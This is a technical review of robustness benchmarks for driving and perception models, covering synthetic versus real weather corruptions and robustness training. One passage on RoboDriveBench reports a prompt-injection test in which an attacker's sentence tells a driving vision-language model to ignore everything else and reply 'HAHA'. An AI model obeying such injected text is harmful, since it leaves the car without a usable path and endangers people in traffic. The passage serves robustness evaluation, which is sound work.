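Some recent driving systems give camera images and a written prompt to a vision-language model, which writes out the coordinates of the path the car should follow. Liao and colleagues built RoboDriveBench, a benchmark for such systems, from 5,689 frames of nuScenes. It includes six sensor corruptions (darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion) and five prompt corruptions.

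The benchmark measures the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path over three seconds, and how often the predicted path hits something. UniAD and VAD, in the table below, are driving systems without a language model.

| System | Path error in metres: clean, fog, snow | Collision rate in %: clean, fog, snow |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66, 0.81, 1.05 | 0.13, 0.56, 0.69 |
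| VAD | 0.72, 0.75, 1.11 | 0.22, 0.30, 0.89 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95, 1.08, 1.10 | 0.58, 0.57, 0.58 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43, 0.62, 0.49 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.21 |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.39, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.17 |

Liao's group concludes that systems with a language model are more robust to sensor corruption. Their snow results support this on both measures. But in fog, path error rises by 45% for the camera-only RoboDriveVLM and by 4% for VAD, though RoboDriveVLM is still more accurate.

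OpenEMMA's score barely changes with the weather, perhaps because it relies on the car's speed and steering over the past five seconds, which it receives along with the images. A system that simply continued the recent movement would score the same in any weather. The version tested is the group's own, with a different language model from the original's and training only on speed and steering. A test with the images blacked out completely would show how much it uses them.

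Fog barely changes RoboDriveVLM's performance when the model uses all its sensors. It has radar as well as LiDAR, and the benchmark leaves the radar data clean. This is reasonable for fog, because radar waves pass through droplets that block a laser, but not for the motion corruption, because a jolt that shakes the cameras also shakes the radar.

Corrupted prompts do much more harm. Randomly deleting words, to imitate lost data packets, raises RoboDriveVLM's path error from 0.39 to 1.35 metres and its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.63%. Random wrong characters raise the error of DriveVLM, another system the group rebuilt, from 0.69 to 1.83 metres. But a car's computer can detect a damaged message with a checksum and request it again, so these faults should be rarer than fog. Passengers' conversation is a more likely disturbance. When the group added remarks about speed signs or the route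 to the prompt, RoboDriveVLM's error rose only to 0.44 metres, but OpenEMMA gave no usable path in 2,919 frames, about half the total.

The benchmark's summary scores treat such failures leniently. For collisions the score is

$$MCC = \frac{\text{collision rate, corrupted}}{\text{collision rate, clean}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{unusable outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}\right)$$

and the collision rates count only usable paths. When an attacker's sentence in the prompt told the model to ignore everything else and reply "HAHA", RoboDriveVLM failed to give a path in 2,916 frames. Its MCC was 101%, practically the same as with no corruption at all. A car that has no path half the time would need to stop or hand over to another system, and neither the collision rate nor the MCC includes the risk of doing that in traffic.

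## Do scores on synthetic corruptions predict performance in real bad weather?

A developer can use a corruption score to estimate how much accuracy a detector will lose in real fog, or to choose between two detectors for use in fog. These uses need different evidence. If real fog lowers every detector's score by 10 points more than simulated fog does, the benchmark underestimates the loss but still ranks the detectors correctly. The ranking can be wrong even when the average loss is right. For example, real and simulated fog might both lower scores by 20 points on average but affect different detectors most, and a developer relying on the benchmark may then choose the wrong one.

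### How much performance is lost

Michaelis and colleagues compared their benchmark with real conditions using BDD100K, 100,000 driving videos labeled by weather and time of day. They trained one Faster R-CNN on clear-weather frames and tested it on rainy and snowy frames, then trained another on daytime frames and tested it on nighttime frames. They also tested their Cityscapes detector on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog of three densities to the Cityscapes images.

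| Test images | AP in clear conditions | AP in the test condition | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, rainy | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99.3% |
| BDD100K, snowy | 27.8 | 23.6 | 84.9% |
| BDD100K, night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 71.7% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.005 per metre | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83.0% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.01 | 36.4 | 25.1 | 69.0% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.02 | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51.4% |
| Cityscapes-C, all corruptions | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

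As a forecast, the 33.4% would have been far too pessimistic for all three real conditions. But Michaelis and colleagues point out that the weather changes in BDD100K are often mild and that many "rainy" frames show only a wet road. The rainy frames also show different scenes from the clear ones. If they contain fewer small, distant cars, they are easier to begin with, which would hide part of the performance loss from rain.

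Only four of the fifteen corruptions in Cityscapes-C are weather effects, so its average score isn't a reliable predictor of performance in real bad weather. A fair test would add ImageNet-C's synthetic snow to BDD100K's clear frames and compare the drop in performance with the drop on BDD100K's real snowy frames.

Foggy Cityscapes has the same street scenes and labels as Cityscapes-C, so differences in scenes don't affect a comparison between them. But its fog is also simulated, so the comparison can only show whether two simulations give similar results. Its thickest fog is moderate, with a visibility of about 150 metres, and real fog can be several times thicker.

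### ACDC: photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) built a harder test for segmentation, *ACDC*, from 4,006 driving photographs, about a thousand each from fog, night, rain and snow. They drove around Switzerland with a GoPro camera and kept only the stretches where the bad conditions were intense. They also drove every route in clear daylight and used GPS to pair each photograph with a clear one of the same place.

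These pairs help with objects that are hard to see. An annotator first labels only what is certain in the bad-weather photograph. In a second pass, the annotator fills in and corrects the rest with the help of the clear photograph, which shows the buildings and kerbs, and the original video, which may show a pedestrian a moment later at closer range. This took 3.3 hours per image, about twice as long as for Cityscapes. ACDC has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can test a Cityscapes network on it unchanged. Sakaridis and colleagues did this with five networks and scored them by mIoU:

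| Network trained on Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

HRNet's published score on Cityscapes is 80.4, so it keeps only 44% of that score on ACDC. In Kamann and Rother's tests with synthetic corruptions, GSCNN, which had almost the same clean score, kept 51%. Synthetic corruptions therefore don't exaggerate the loss on ACDC, although they seemed to on BDD100K. Real bad weather includes both damp roads and snowstorms, and no single average can predict the loss in both.

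Little of HRNet's drop in score comes from information missing from the images. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on ACDC's training images, it scored 75.0. They also estimated how much unreadable regions matter by crediting a network for marking as uncertain exactly the regions where annotators had needed help. This raised the score of a DeepLabv3+ trained on ACDC from 59.2 to 67.1 at night, but only from 70.5 to 72.0 in snow.

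#### How much of the loss is due to weather

ACDC differs from Cityscapes in more than visual conditions. It includes highways and rural roads, and its images come from a different camera, which sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that, because both datasets were recorded in central Europe, location plays no part and comparing them isolates the effect of visual conditions.

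Scores for single classes suggest that such differences matter. HRNet's road IoU is only 57.3 in fog and 65.0 in rain, although the road starts right in front of the car, where there is hardly any fog to look through. After training on ACDC, its road IoU is 95.3 over all conditions. Wet or snowy road surfaces and an unfamiliar camera may each explain some of the failure.

The 2021 version of the dataset has labels only for the bad-weather photograph in each pair. With labels for the clear photographs too, researchers could measure how much a Cityscapes network's score drops because of the new camera and roads alone. Any further drop on the bad-weather photographs would be mostly due to the weather.

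ACDC also shows that the ranking of the networks depends on the condition. DeepLabv2 is last of the five in fog and first at night. A single synthetic score gives only one ranking, so it can't match both.

### A correlation of 0.76

The main study of ranking is *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* by Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025). They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested each on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3. They then computed the correlation between the two sets of mIoU scores, which would be 1 if the scores lay exactly on a rising line and 0 if they had no linear relation.

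They did the same for four pairs of one synthetic corruption and one real condition. The last column below converts each correlation *r* into a chance of choosing correctly: if someone picks two networks at random, how often does the one with the better synthetic score also have the better real score? If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the answer is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

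and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Synthetic test | Real test (ACDC) | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all fifteen corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather for this purpose. Each network's worst score across the fifteen corruptions, called the GAM, matched performance on ACDC slightly better than its mean score did. The match also held for two other measures of segmentation accuracy.

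They caution, though, that synthetic corruptions are "not universally reliable across all corruption types", and that simulated fog and brightness don't capture what happens in real fog and at night. Choosing a network for foggy roads by its simulated fog score would be only slightly better than choosing at random.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* presents the same analysis in its appendix. It comes from the same research group and refers to the other paper for details, so it isn't an independent replication. Agnihotri and colleagues treat the weak positive correlations for fog and brightness as failures of the proxy, whereas *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* treats them as further support for using synthetic tests.

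### Could clean performance explain the match?

A network that scores higher on clean Cityscapes images also tends to score higher on corrupted ones and on photographs of Swiss snow. Scores on synthetic corruptions and real weather could therefore rise together even if resistance to one had nothing to do with resistance to the other. Agnihotri and colleagues report no correction for this effect.

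An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Let *C*, *S* and *R* be a network's clean, synthetic and real-weather scores, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that

$$S = 0.87\,C + U, \qquad R = 0.87\,C + V$$

where *U* and *V* are independent random amounts. *U* might reflect how well the network copes with JPEG blocks, and *V* how well it copes with wet asphalt. Since *C* is all that the two scores share, their correlation is 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.76. That is the figure in the study, in a world where the corruption benchmark reveals nothing about real weather beyond what the clean score already shows. If two networks in this world had the same clean score, the one with the better synthetic score would be no more likely to do better in snow.

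The clean score would even be the better predictor here, with a correlation of 0.87 instead of 0.76. It would also take less computation, because the tester runs each network on one set of images instead of fifteen.

Statisticians test for this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores are related among models with the same third score. If $r_{SR}$ is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and $r_{SC}$ and $r_{RC}$ are their correlations with the clean score, it is

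$$r_{SR \cdot C} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SC}^2)(1 - r_{RC}^2)}}$$

If we take the measured correlation of 0.759 between synthetic and real scores, and invented correlations of 0.87 between each of them and the clean score, the partial correlation controlling for the clean score is 0.01. If both correlations with the clean score were 0.70, it would be 0.53. If they were 0.80 for the synthetic score and 0.50 for the real one, it would be 0.69, and the benchmark would be very informative.

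#### Which case is more likely

The link between clean and synthetic scores is probably strong. Across the nine COCO detectors in Michaelis's main comparison, clean AP and mPC have a correlation of 0.97. This falls to 0.85 without Hybrid Task Cascade, which is far ahead of the rest on both scores. For the six segmentation networks whose Cityscapes averages from Kamann and Rother appear above, the correlation is about 0.8.

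The link between clean and real scores may be weaker. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a DeepLabv2 that scores 65.1 on clean Cityscapes images, about 15 points less than HRNet, yet beats HRNet by 2.7 points on ACDC. They suspect that large networks such as HRNet overfit to Cityscapes. If this happens often, clean scores predict real ones poorly, and corruption tests can add more to the prediction. But two networks are too few to show how often it happens, and Agnihotri's group tested neither of these models.

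The most serious doubt about the study is still whether clean performance explains the correlation. The networks were all trained on Cityscapes, so anyone with the trained models can resolve this in a few hours by computing the missing clean scores and the partial correlation that controls for them.

### Why frost matched real fog better than fog did

Scores on synthetic frost, an overlay of ice photographs, correlate with performance in real fog almost twice as strongly as scores on simulated fog do. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may change images in ways that affect networks similarly.

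The simulated fog may match badly because it ignores distance. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ network on each ACDC condition, and the fog network scored lower than the others on people, riders and bicycles. They explain that these objects are small when far away, and fog removes most of their contrast. Running the same models on Foggy Cityscapes would show whether accounting for distance improves the match. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to extend the analysis to 3D Common Corruptions, which would test the same idea.

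Distance could explain why synthetic fog is a poor predictor, but not why frost is a good one. Frost may be a better all-round test. It hides some parts of the image and leaves others clear, and a network that copes with this may be good in general. Another possible explanation is that ACDC's fog photographs were taken through a windscreen, and moisture on the glass could blur and whiten patches of the image somewhat as frost does.

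The match could also be luck, since fifteen corruptions and four real conditions make 60 possible pairs, and some will match well by chance. All 60 correlations would be more informative than the four that Agnihotri's group discuss. If synthetic snow imitates real snow, its scores should correlate better with scores on real snow than with scores on real rain or night. Roughly equal correlations would mean that it measures general ability.

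#### Snow on the ground and black skies

The high correlation for snow, 0.867, needs the same check, because ImageNet-C's snow leaves out much of what makes ACDC's snow hard. ImageNet-C adds only falling flakes, while ACDC's photographs also show snow on the ground. On ACDC's snow images, all five Cityscapes networks almost completely fail on terrain, the class for grass and soil, with IoU between 0.0 and 4.1, compared with 25 to 43 in rain. Falling flakes can't cause this error, so the correlation can't come from reproducing it.

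The five networks fail similarly at night, scoring between 0.1 and 6.6 for the sky, compared with between 80 and 97 in rain. This is presumably because they learned from Cityscapes that the sky is bright. RefineNet's sky score drops from 96.6 to 0.1, which alone lowers its mIoU over 19 classes by 5.1 points, about a fifth of its total gap between rain and night.

The brightness corruption unsurprisingly predicts this badly, since it makes images lighter. None of the fifteen corruptions imitates darkness or rain, so half of ACDC has no direct counterpart in the benchmark. The average still correlates at 0.759, which suggests that both tests reflect some general quality of the networks, perhaps robustness or simply clean performance.

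Making synthetic weather look more realistic might not help much. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting models, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow to match real photographs. At every severity level, the synthetic images must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real ones on two measures of appearance for rain and two for snow. The paper states that this checks appearance, not whether the models would rank the same way in real weather. In Agnihotri's study, the synthetic snow looked different from real snow to a person, yet it had the highest correlation of all.

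*CrowdCC* also compares how its corruptions rank the models. It keeps corruptions that give similar rankings, because the models may be failing for different reasons. Frost and fog may also cause failures for different reasons, so a developer who made a network more resistant to frost because of the 0.680 might gain nothing in fog.

### Twenty-six networks at one severity level

Agnihotri's group list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes, some of which they tested at two crop sizes. If these were 26 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation would run from about 0.53 to 0.89. The interval for the correlation between simulated and real fog would run from −0.04 to 0.65, which includes zero, and the interval for frost and real fog would run from 0.40 to 0.85. The last two intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether frost predicts performance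 in real fog better than simulated fog does.

The true uncertainty is greater because many of the networks are closely related. Six are SegFormer models and five are InternImage models, in different sizes. If InternImage happens to do well on both tests, it adds five points to the upper end of the line, but those points are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

The list also mixes old and new designs, from UNet (2015) to InternImage, which the paper dates to 2023. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer usually has a shortlist of good, recent networks that differ much less. If the synthetic scores on the shortlist vary *k* times as much as in the full list, and the scatter around the trend line stays the same, a correlation of *r* becomes

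$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

If the networks varied half as much (*k* = 0.5), the correlation would fall from 0.759 to 0.50, and the network with the better synthetic score would be the better network in about 67% of pairs instead of 77%. A developer comparing more similar networks therefore has a much harder task than comparing these 26, which span eight years.

#### What the other severity levels could show

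Agnihotri and colleagues use only severity level 3 in the study because they consider level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They say testing the other levels would be a useful extension. The choice of level can matter because two networks can change rank as severity changes, as GSCNN and Xception-71 do under noise.

The missing levels could also help show whether synthetic scores predict performance on ACDC better than clean scores do. As a corruption gets weaker, the synthetic score approaches the clean score, so clean images are in effect level 0. A researcher could plot the correlation with ACDC at every level from 0 to 5. If it rises from level 0 to level 3, the corruptions improve the prediction. If it is highest at level 0, a developer would do better to rank the networks by their clean scores.

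### Detectors in real weather

DetecBench covers more than twice as many models as the segmentation study but contains only synthetic corruptions. Its clean and corrupted scores correlate strongly, so clean performance would confound a comparison with real weather at least as much as in the segmentation study. COCO-O (2023) could provide real images for this comparison. It shows COCO's object classes under natural changes but mixes bad weather with sketches, cartoons and paintings, so a researcher would have to score the weather images separately.

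For LiDAR, *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a small comparison between simulated and real fog. It takes detectors trained on KITTI's clear scans and tests them without further training on 442 foggy samples from DENSE, with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. It also reports scores in the simulated fog of Dong's KITTI-C. DENSE, also called Seeing Through Fog, is the dataset of real scans on which Hahner and colleagues tested their fog simulation. According to Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets*, the DENSE team drove more than 10,000 km in northern Europe and labelled 100,000 objects. The table gives AP for cars at moderate difficulty.

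| Detector | Sensors | KITTI, clear | KITTI-C, simulated fog | DENSE, real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 84.4 | 79.5 | 13.8 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 81.6 | 74.1 | 30.5 |
| PointRCNN | LiDAR | 80.6 | 72.1 | 28.6 |
| Part-A² | LiDAR | 82.5 | 71.6 | 21.3 |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 78.4 | 64.3 | 23.9 |
| Focals Conv | Both | 85.9 | 44.6 | 4.3 |
| DiffFusion | Both | 85.1 | 73.4 | 31.9 |

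DiffFusion is the paper's own detector, which cleans up the image and fills in missing LiDAR points before it looks for cars.

Simulated fog greatly underestimates the loss in real fog. SECOND keeps 91% of its clear-weather score in the simulated fog of KITTI-C, but only 37% in the real fog of DENSE. The true gap is probably wider, because the DENSE test accepts boxes with an IoU of 0.5, while KITTI's usual rule for cars requires 0.7.

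Simulated fog is hardly better at predicting the ranking. The five LiDAR-only detectors form ten pairs, and simulated fog orders five of those pairs correctly, which is what guessing would achieve on average. PV-RCNN is the best of the five in simulated fog and the worst in real fog. Focals Conv, which is not one of the five, is last by a wide margin in both. This gives some support to the warning about it in KITTI-C, even though the camera fog there didn't match the LiDAR fog.

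He and colleagues attribute the drop on DENSE to the difference between synthetic and real fog. But the detectors also faced new roads and a different sensor setup, and PV-RCNN's score suggests that these changes caused much of the drop. When Hahner and colleagues trained the same five designs on clear scans from DENSE itself, PV-RCNN had the highest AP in dense fog, 46.0. Fog alone is therefore unlikely to explain why it came last after training on KITTI. To separate the two causes, He and colleagues would need to test the KITTI-trained detectors on DENSE's clear scans as well. If PV-RCNN also did badly there, its score of 13.8 would mainly reflect the move to another dataset, and the comparison would not be evidence against the simulated fog.

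## Training against corruptions and whether the gains carry over

Another way to test a corruption score is to train a network to improve its score, then check whether it also does better in real weather. Most such training uses data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule is that these copies must not use the fifteen test corruptions. But a developer can follow the rule and still fit a network to the benchmark, because other effects can look much like the test corruptions.

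In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using one kind of alteration for each. They then tested all the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained on geometric alterations, such as shifts, still did much better than one trained on clean images, but colour changes brought no gain. The researchers had overlaid several altered copies of each picture during training, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

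### Measuring the resemblance

Mintun's group describe an alteration *t* by how much it changes, on average, the features that a classifier computes from an image *x*:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the last hidden layer of a network trained without any of the alterations under study. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a}\; \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

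where *a* runs over 100,000 alterations drawn from the scheme, and *c* over random instances of the corruption.

The formula uses the closest alteration instead of the average one because a network needs only a few training examples that resemble the test corruption. When the group trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. So a scheme can consist mostly of irrelevant effects and still prepare a network for the test.

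The group then trained networks with 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine common image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the network's error, so schemes that matched the corruption more closely generally led to fewer errors. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If the gains come from training on images that resemble the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose features were furthest from ImageNet-C's, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They adjusted the strengths so that a normally trained network makes about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They chose the ten corruptions before looking at the results of any training method.

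The table gives the share of images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement on each, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment (operations chosen by a search) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 and 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 and 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 and 1.1 |
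| AugMix (mixed operations) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 and 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 and 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Mintun et al. explain that a broad augmentation scheme is more likely to include something close to any given corruption.

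Five models whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra training data changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points from one set to the other, with no consistent loss, so the new set isn't simply harder.

The remaining gains are uneven across corruptions. Nearly half of AugMix's 5.3 points come from one corruption, blue sample noise, which the group admits is conceptually similar to impulse noise, although their measure put the two far apart. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian score 57.3 and 57.2, against 57.4 for standard training.

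These results undermine the use of the four extra corruptions that developers are allowed to tune on. Two of these, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, are so similar to the test corruptions that a good score on them doesn't show that a method generalises. Mintun and colleagues recommend a second, held-out set of dissimilar corruptions.

We can't use ImageNet-C-bar to tell whether a method helps in real weather, though. Its corruptions were chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and real fog may well be closer to ImageNet-C than a checkerboard pattern is. Testing for real weather requires photographs taken in bad conditions.

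### Training on repainted images

Michaelis and colleagues tested one training method on both kinds of images. They repainted every training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, keeping the objects and their boxes in place, and trained Faster R-CNN on the original and repainted images together. They aimed to make the detector rely more on shape and less on texture, as Geirhos and colleagues had done with classifiers.

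In the table, the last column divides the gain by the points that the normally trained detector had lost relative to its clean score.

| Test images | AP, standard | AP, with repainted copies | Relative gain | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | 48.6 | 56.2 | 16% | 24% |
| COCO-C | 18.2 | 20.4 | 12% | 12% |
| Cityscapes-C | 12.2 | 17.2 | 41% | 21% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.02 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 40% | 42% |
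| BDD100K, rainy | 27.6 | 28.0 | 1% | – |
| BDD100K, snowy | 23.6 | 24.2 | 3% | 14% |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 5% | 12% |

On clean images, the combined training cost 1.7 points on COCO and practically nothing on the other datasets.

The relative gains overstate how much better the method works on synthetic corruptions than in real weather. The 41% gain on Cityscapes-C is so large partly because the detector started from only 12.2, while real snow lowered its score by only 4.2 points and so left little to recover. As a share of the loss, the gains in snow and at night are about the same as on COCO-C. They are still small in absolute terms, and a difference of 0.6 AP isn't reliable without repeated training runs. Rain lowered the score by just 0.2 points, which is too little to test the method.

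Recovery is notably high for simulated fog, at 42% of the loss. This is probably because Foggy Cityscapes fades the texture of distant objects but leaves their outlines in place, which suits a network trained to use shape. Real night scenes also add headlights, reflections and black skies, which repainting doesn't prepare a network for.

The detector that Michaelis's group trained only on repainted images fits this explanation. On all three corrupted datasets, it kept 13 to 18 percentage points more of its clean score than the standard detector did. At night it kept slightly less, 70.0% compared with the standard detector's 71.7%. A developer who judged the method by rPC would have expected an improvement at night.

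#### Shape or noise?

The gains on Cityscapes-C may also come from noise in the repainted training images. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, applied the same repainting technique to Cityscapes and found the resulting images quite noisy. Training on such images could make a network robust to noise without changing how much it relies on shape. ImageNet-C has three noise corruptions, so this would raise the average considerably.

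To avoid adding noise, Kamann's group use the labels. They fill each class in a training image with one random flat colour and blend the result with the photograph, so that most of the texture disappears. They do this for half of the images in each training step. With the Xception-41 backbone, the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ changed as follows:

| Cityscapes images | Standard | Painting-by-Numbers |
|---|---|---|
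| Clean | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.9 | 46.9 |
| Fog | 57.6 | 65.7 |
| Brightness | 63.6 | 73.4 |
| Snow | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| JPEG compression | 38.5 | 15.7 |

The group attribute the losses under blur and JPEG compression to the damage both do to outlines. They also have direct evidence that the network uses shape more. When they replaced the texture of every car with the average car colour, a ResNet-50 version trained with their method still found 78.6% of the car pixels, compared with 24.5% for the standard network.

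However, blending a surface with a flat colour at 70 to 99% opacity is, within each object, the same operation as the uniform fog in COD10K-C, so some of the gain in fog may come from training on it. The method gains most on noise, but Kamann and colleagues chose the blending range by testing on Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions. That improvement is probably real, since flat colours don't look like noise, but its size may be overstated.

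### Training with 3D effects

Kar and colleagues built their depth-based effects for training as well as testing. They further trained the transformer that predicts surface normals on ImageNet-C's corruptions, then added their own focus blur, camera motion and lighting. Lower errors are better, and the OASIS errors are in degrees.

| Test images | Base model | Trained on 2D corruptions | Trained on 2D and 3D |
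|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C's corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| 3D Common Corruptions | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| Focus blur from After Effects | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |
| OASIS photographs | 24.42 | 23.67 | 24.65 |

The After Effects result is the best evidence that 3D training helps on images made by a program other than the one used for training. But those images test focus blur, which the network had trained on. The result therefore shows that the gain carries over between two simulations of one effect, not that it extends to effects absent from training. The first two rows can't show that either, because their averages include effects from training.

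On OASIS, a varied collection of real photographs, 2D training reduces the error slightly, but adding the 3D effects raises it to slightly above where it started. Kar's group caution that results on OASIS sometimes vary widely because its ground truth is sparse, so a difference of one degree may not be meaningful. Another version, trained so that its predictions agree across tasks, had an error of 23.89.

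The photographs in OASIS were not selected for blur or bad light. Kar and colleagues use them to check that robustness training does no harm on ordinary images, and the result is reassuring. Whether 3D training helps with real blur is still an open question. Researchers could test this on photographs like the defocused ones in *RealX3D*, which come with laser scans of the rooms.

### Recent methods on corrupted and real street scenes

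The most direct comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who report results for six segmentation designs on both Cityscapes-C and the real weather of ACDC. Early in training, their method compares how the filters in a network's first stage respond to clean and altered images. It keeps the most stable half of the filters and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of those it kept. The table shows the resulting change in mIoU.

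| Network | Cityscapes-C | ACDC fog | ACDC night | ACDC rain | ACDC snow | ACDC average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | +3.0 | +0.8 | −2.3 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | +1.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | +2.2 | +5.2 | −5.4 | −2.9 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 | +5.1 | +0.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 |

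The average gain is about 4 points on Cityscapes-C but less than 1 on ACDC, where most of it comes from GCNet. Mask2Former improves the most on the synthetic corruptions and gets slightly worse in real weather. The networks start from broadly similar scores on both datasets, so a low starting point can't explain the difference, though it partly could for repainted images.

Yang's group describe ACDC as a success because most of the networks improve. Four of the six do, two of them by 0.1 points. The gains are most convincing in fog, where five networks improve and one is unchanged. In the other conditions, the changes go in both directions and are often larger than the average gain, which suggests that chance explains a good deal of them.

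Across eleven classifiers, the same method lowers mean corruption error by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, where four of the eleven get slightly worse. There are fewer results for object detection, but they are more favourable. Faster R-CNN gains 0.7 AP on COCO-C. On DWD, a driving dataset that Yang and colleagues count as real-world weather, it gains 1.6 on rainy nights and 0.4 at rainy dusk.

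#### Practising the whole test

Some recent work trains and tests on the same corruptions. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboDistill, a car detector for camera and LiDAR that uses the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model (SAM). Before training the detector, the group teach this encoder to reconstruct clean driving images from corrupted ones, using every corruption type in Dong's benchmark at all five severity levels. They then test the detector on that benchmark.

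On Dong's KITTI-C, the detector scores 56.8 AP in simulated rain with the ordinary SAM encoder and 86.8 with the specially trained one, almost as high as the 88.1 on clean scenes. The gains are 0.6 to 1.5 points for three corruptions that affect only the LiDAR scan, where training on images should matter little.

The paper calls the corruptions "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data, but they were part of the image encoder's training. That training also introduced driving images as well as corruptions, and a comparison with an encoder trained to reconstruct masked but otherwise clean driving images would show how much each contributed. On KITTI, RoboDistill builds on Focals Conv, a detector that even light synthetic image fog disrupts badly, so part of the gain may come from repairing that one weakness.

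The paper reports no test in real weather and no detection score on a held-out type of corruption. It does compare encoders trained on one kind of noise and tested on others, using reconstruction loss, where lower is supposed to be better. But the two encoders tested on the same noise they were trained on have the highest losses, about 72 and 73, compared with 53 to 64 for most other combinations. Either training on a noise made reconstruction under that noise worse, or the scale is reversed and higher is better. If the scale is reversed, the table would show the specialisation expected from Mintun's results.

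#### A test with held-out corruptions

Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev, the add-on that predicts the current bird's-eye-view map from the previous one, on fog, brightness, lost frames and two adversarial attacks. They held out snow, darkness, dead cameras, noise and a third attack for testing. For Lift-Splat-Shoot, IoU rose by an average of 19.1 points on the corruptions used in training and 19.7 on the held-out ones. For BEVFormer, the gains were 15.4 and 14.9 points.

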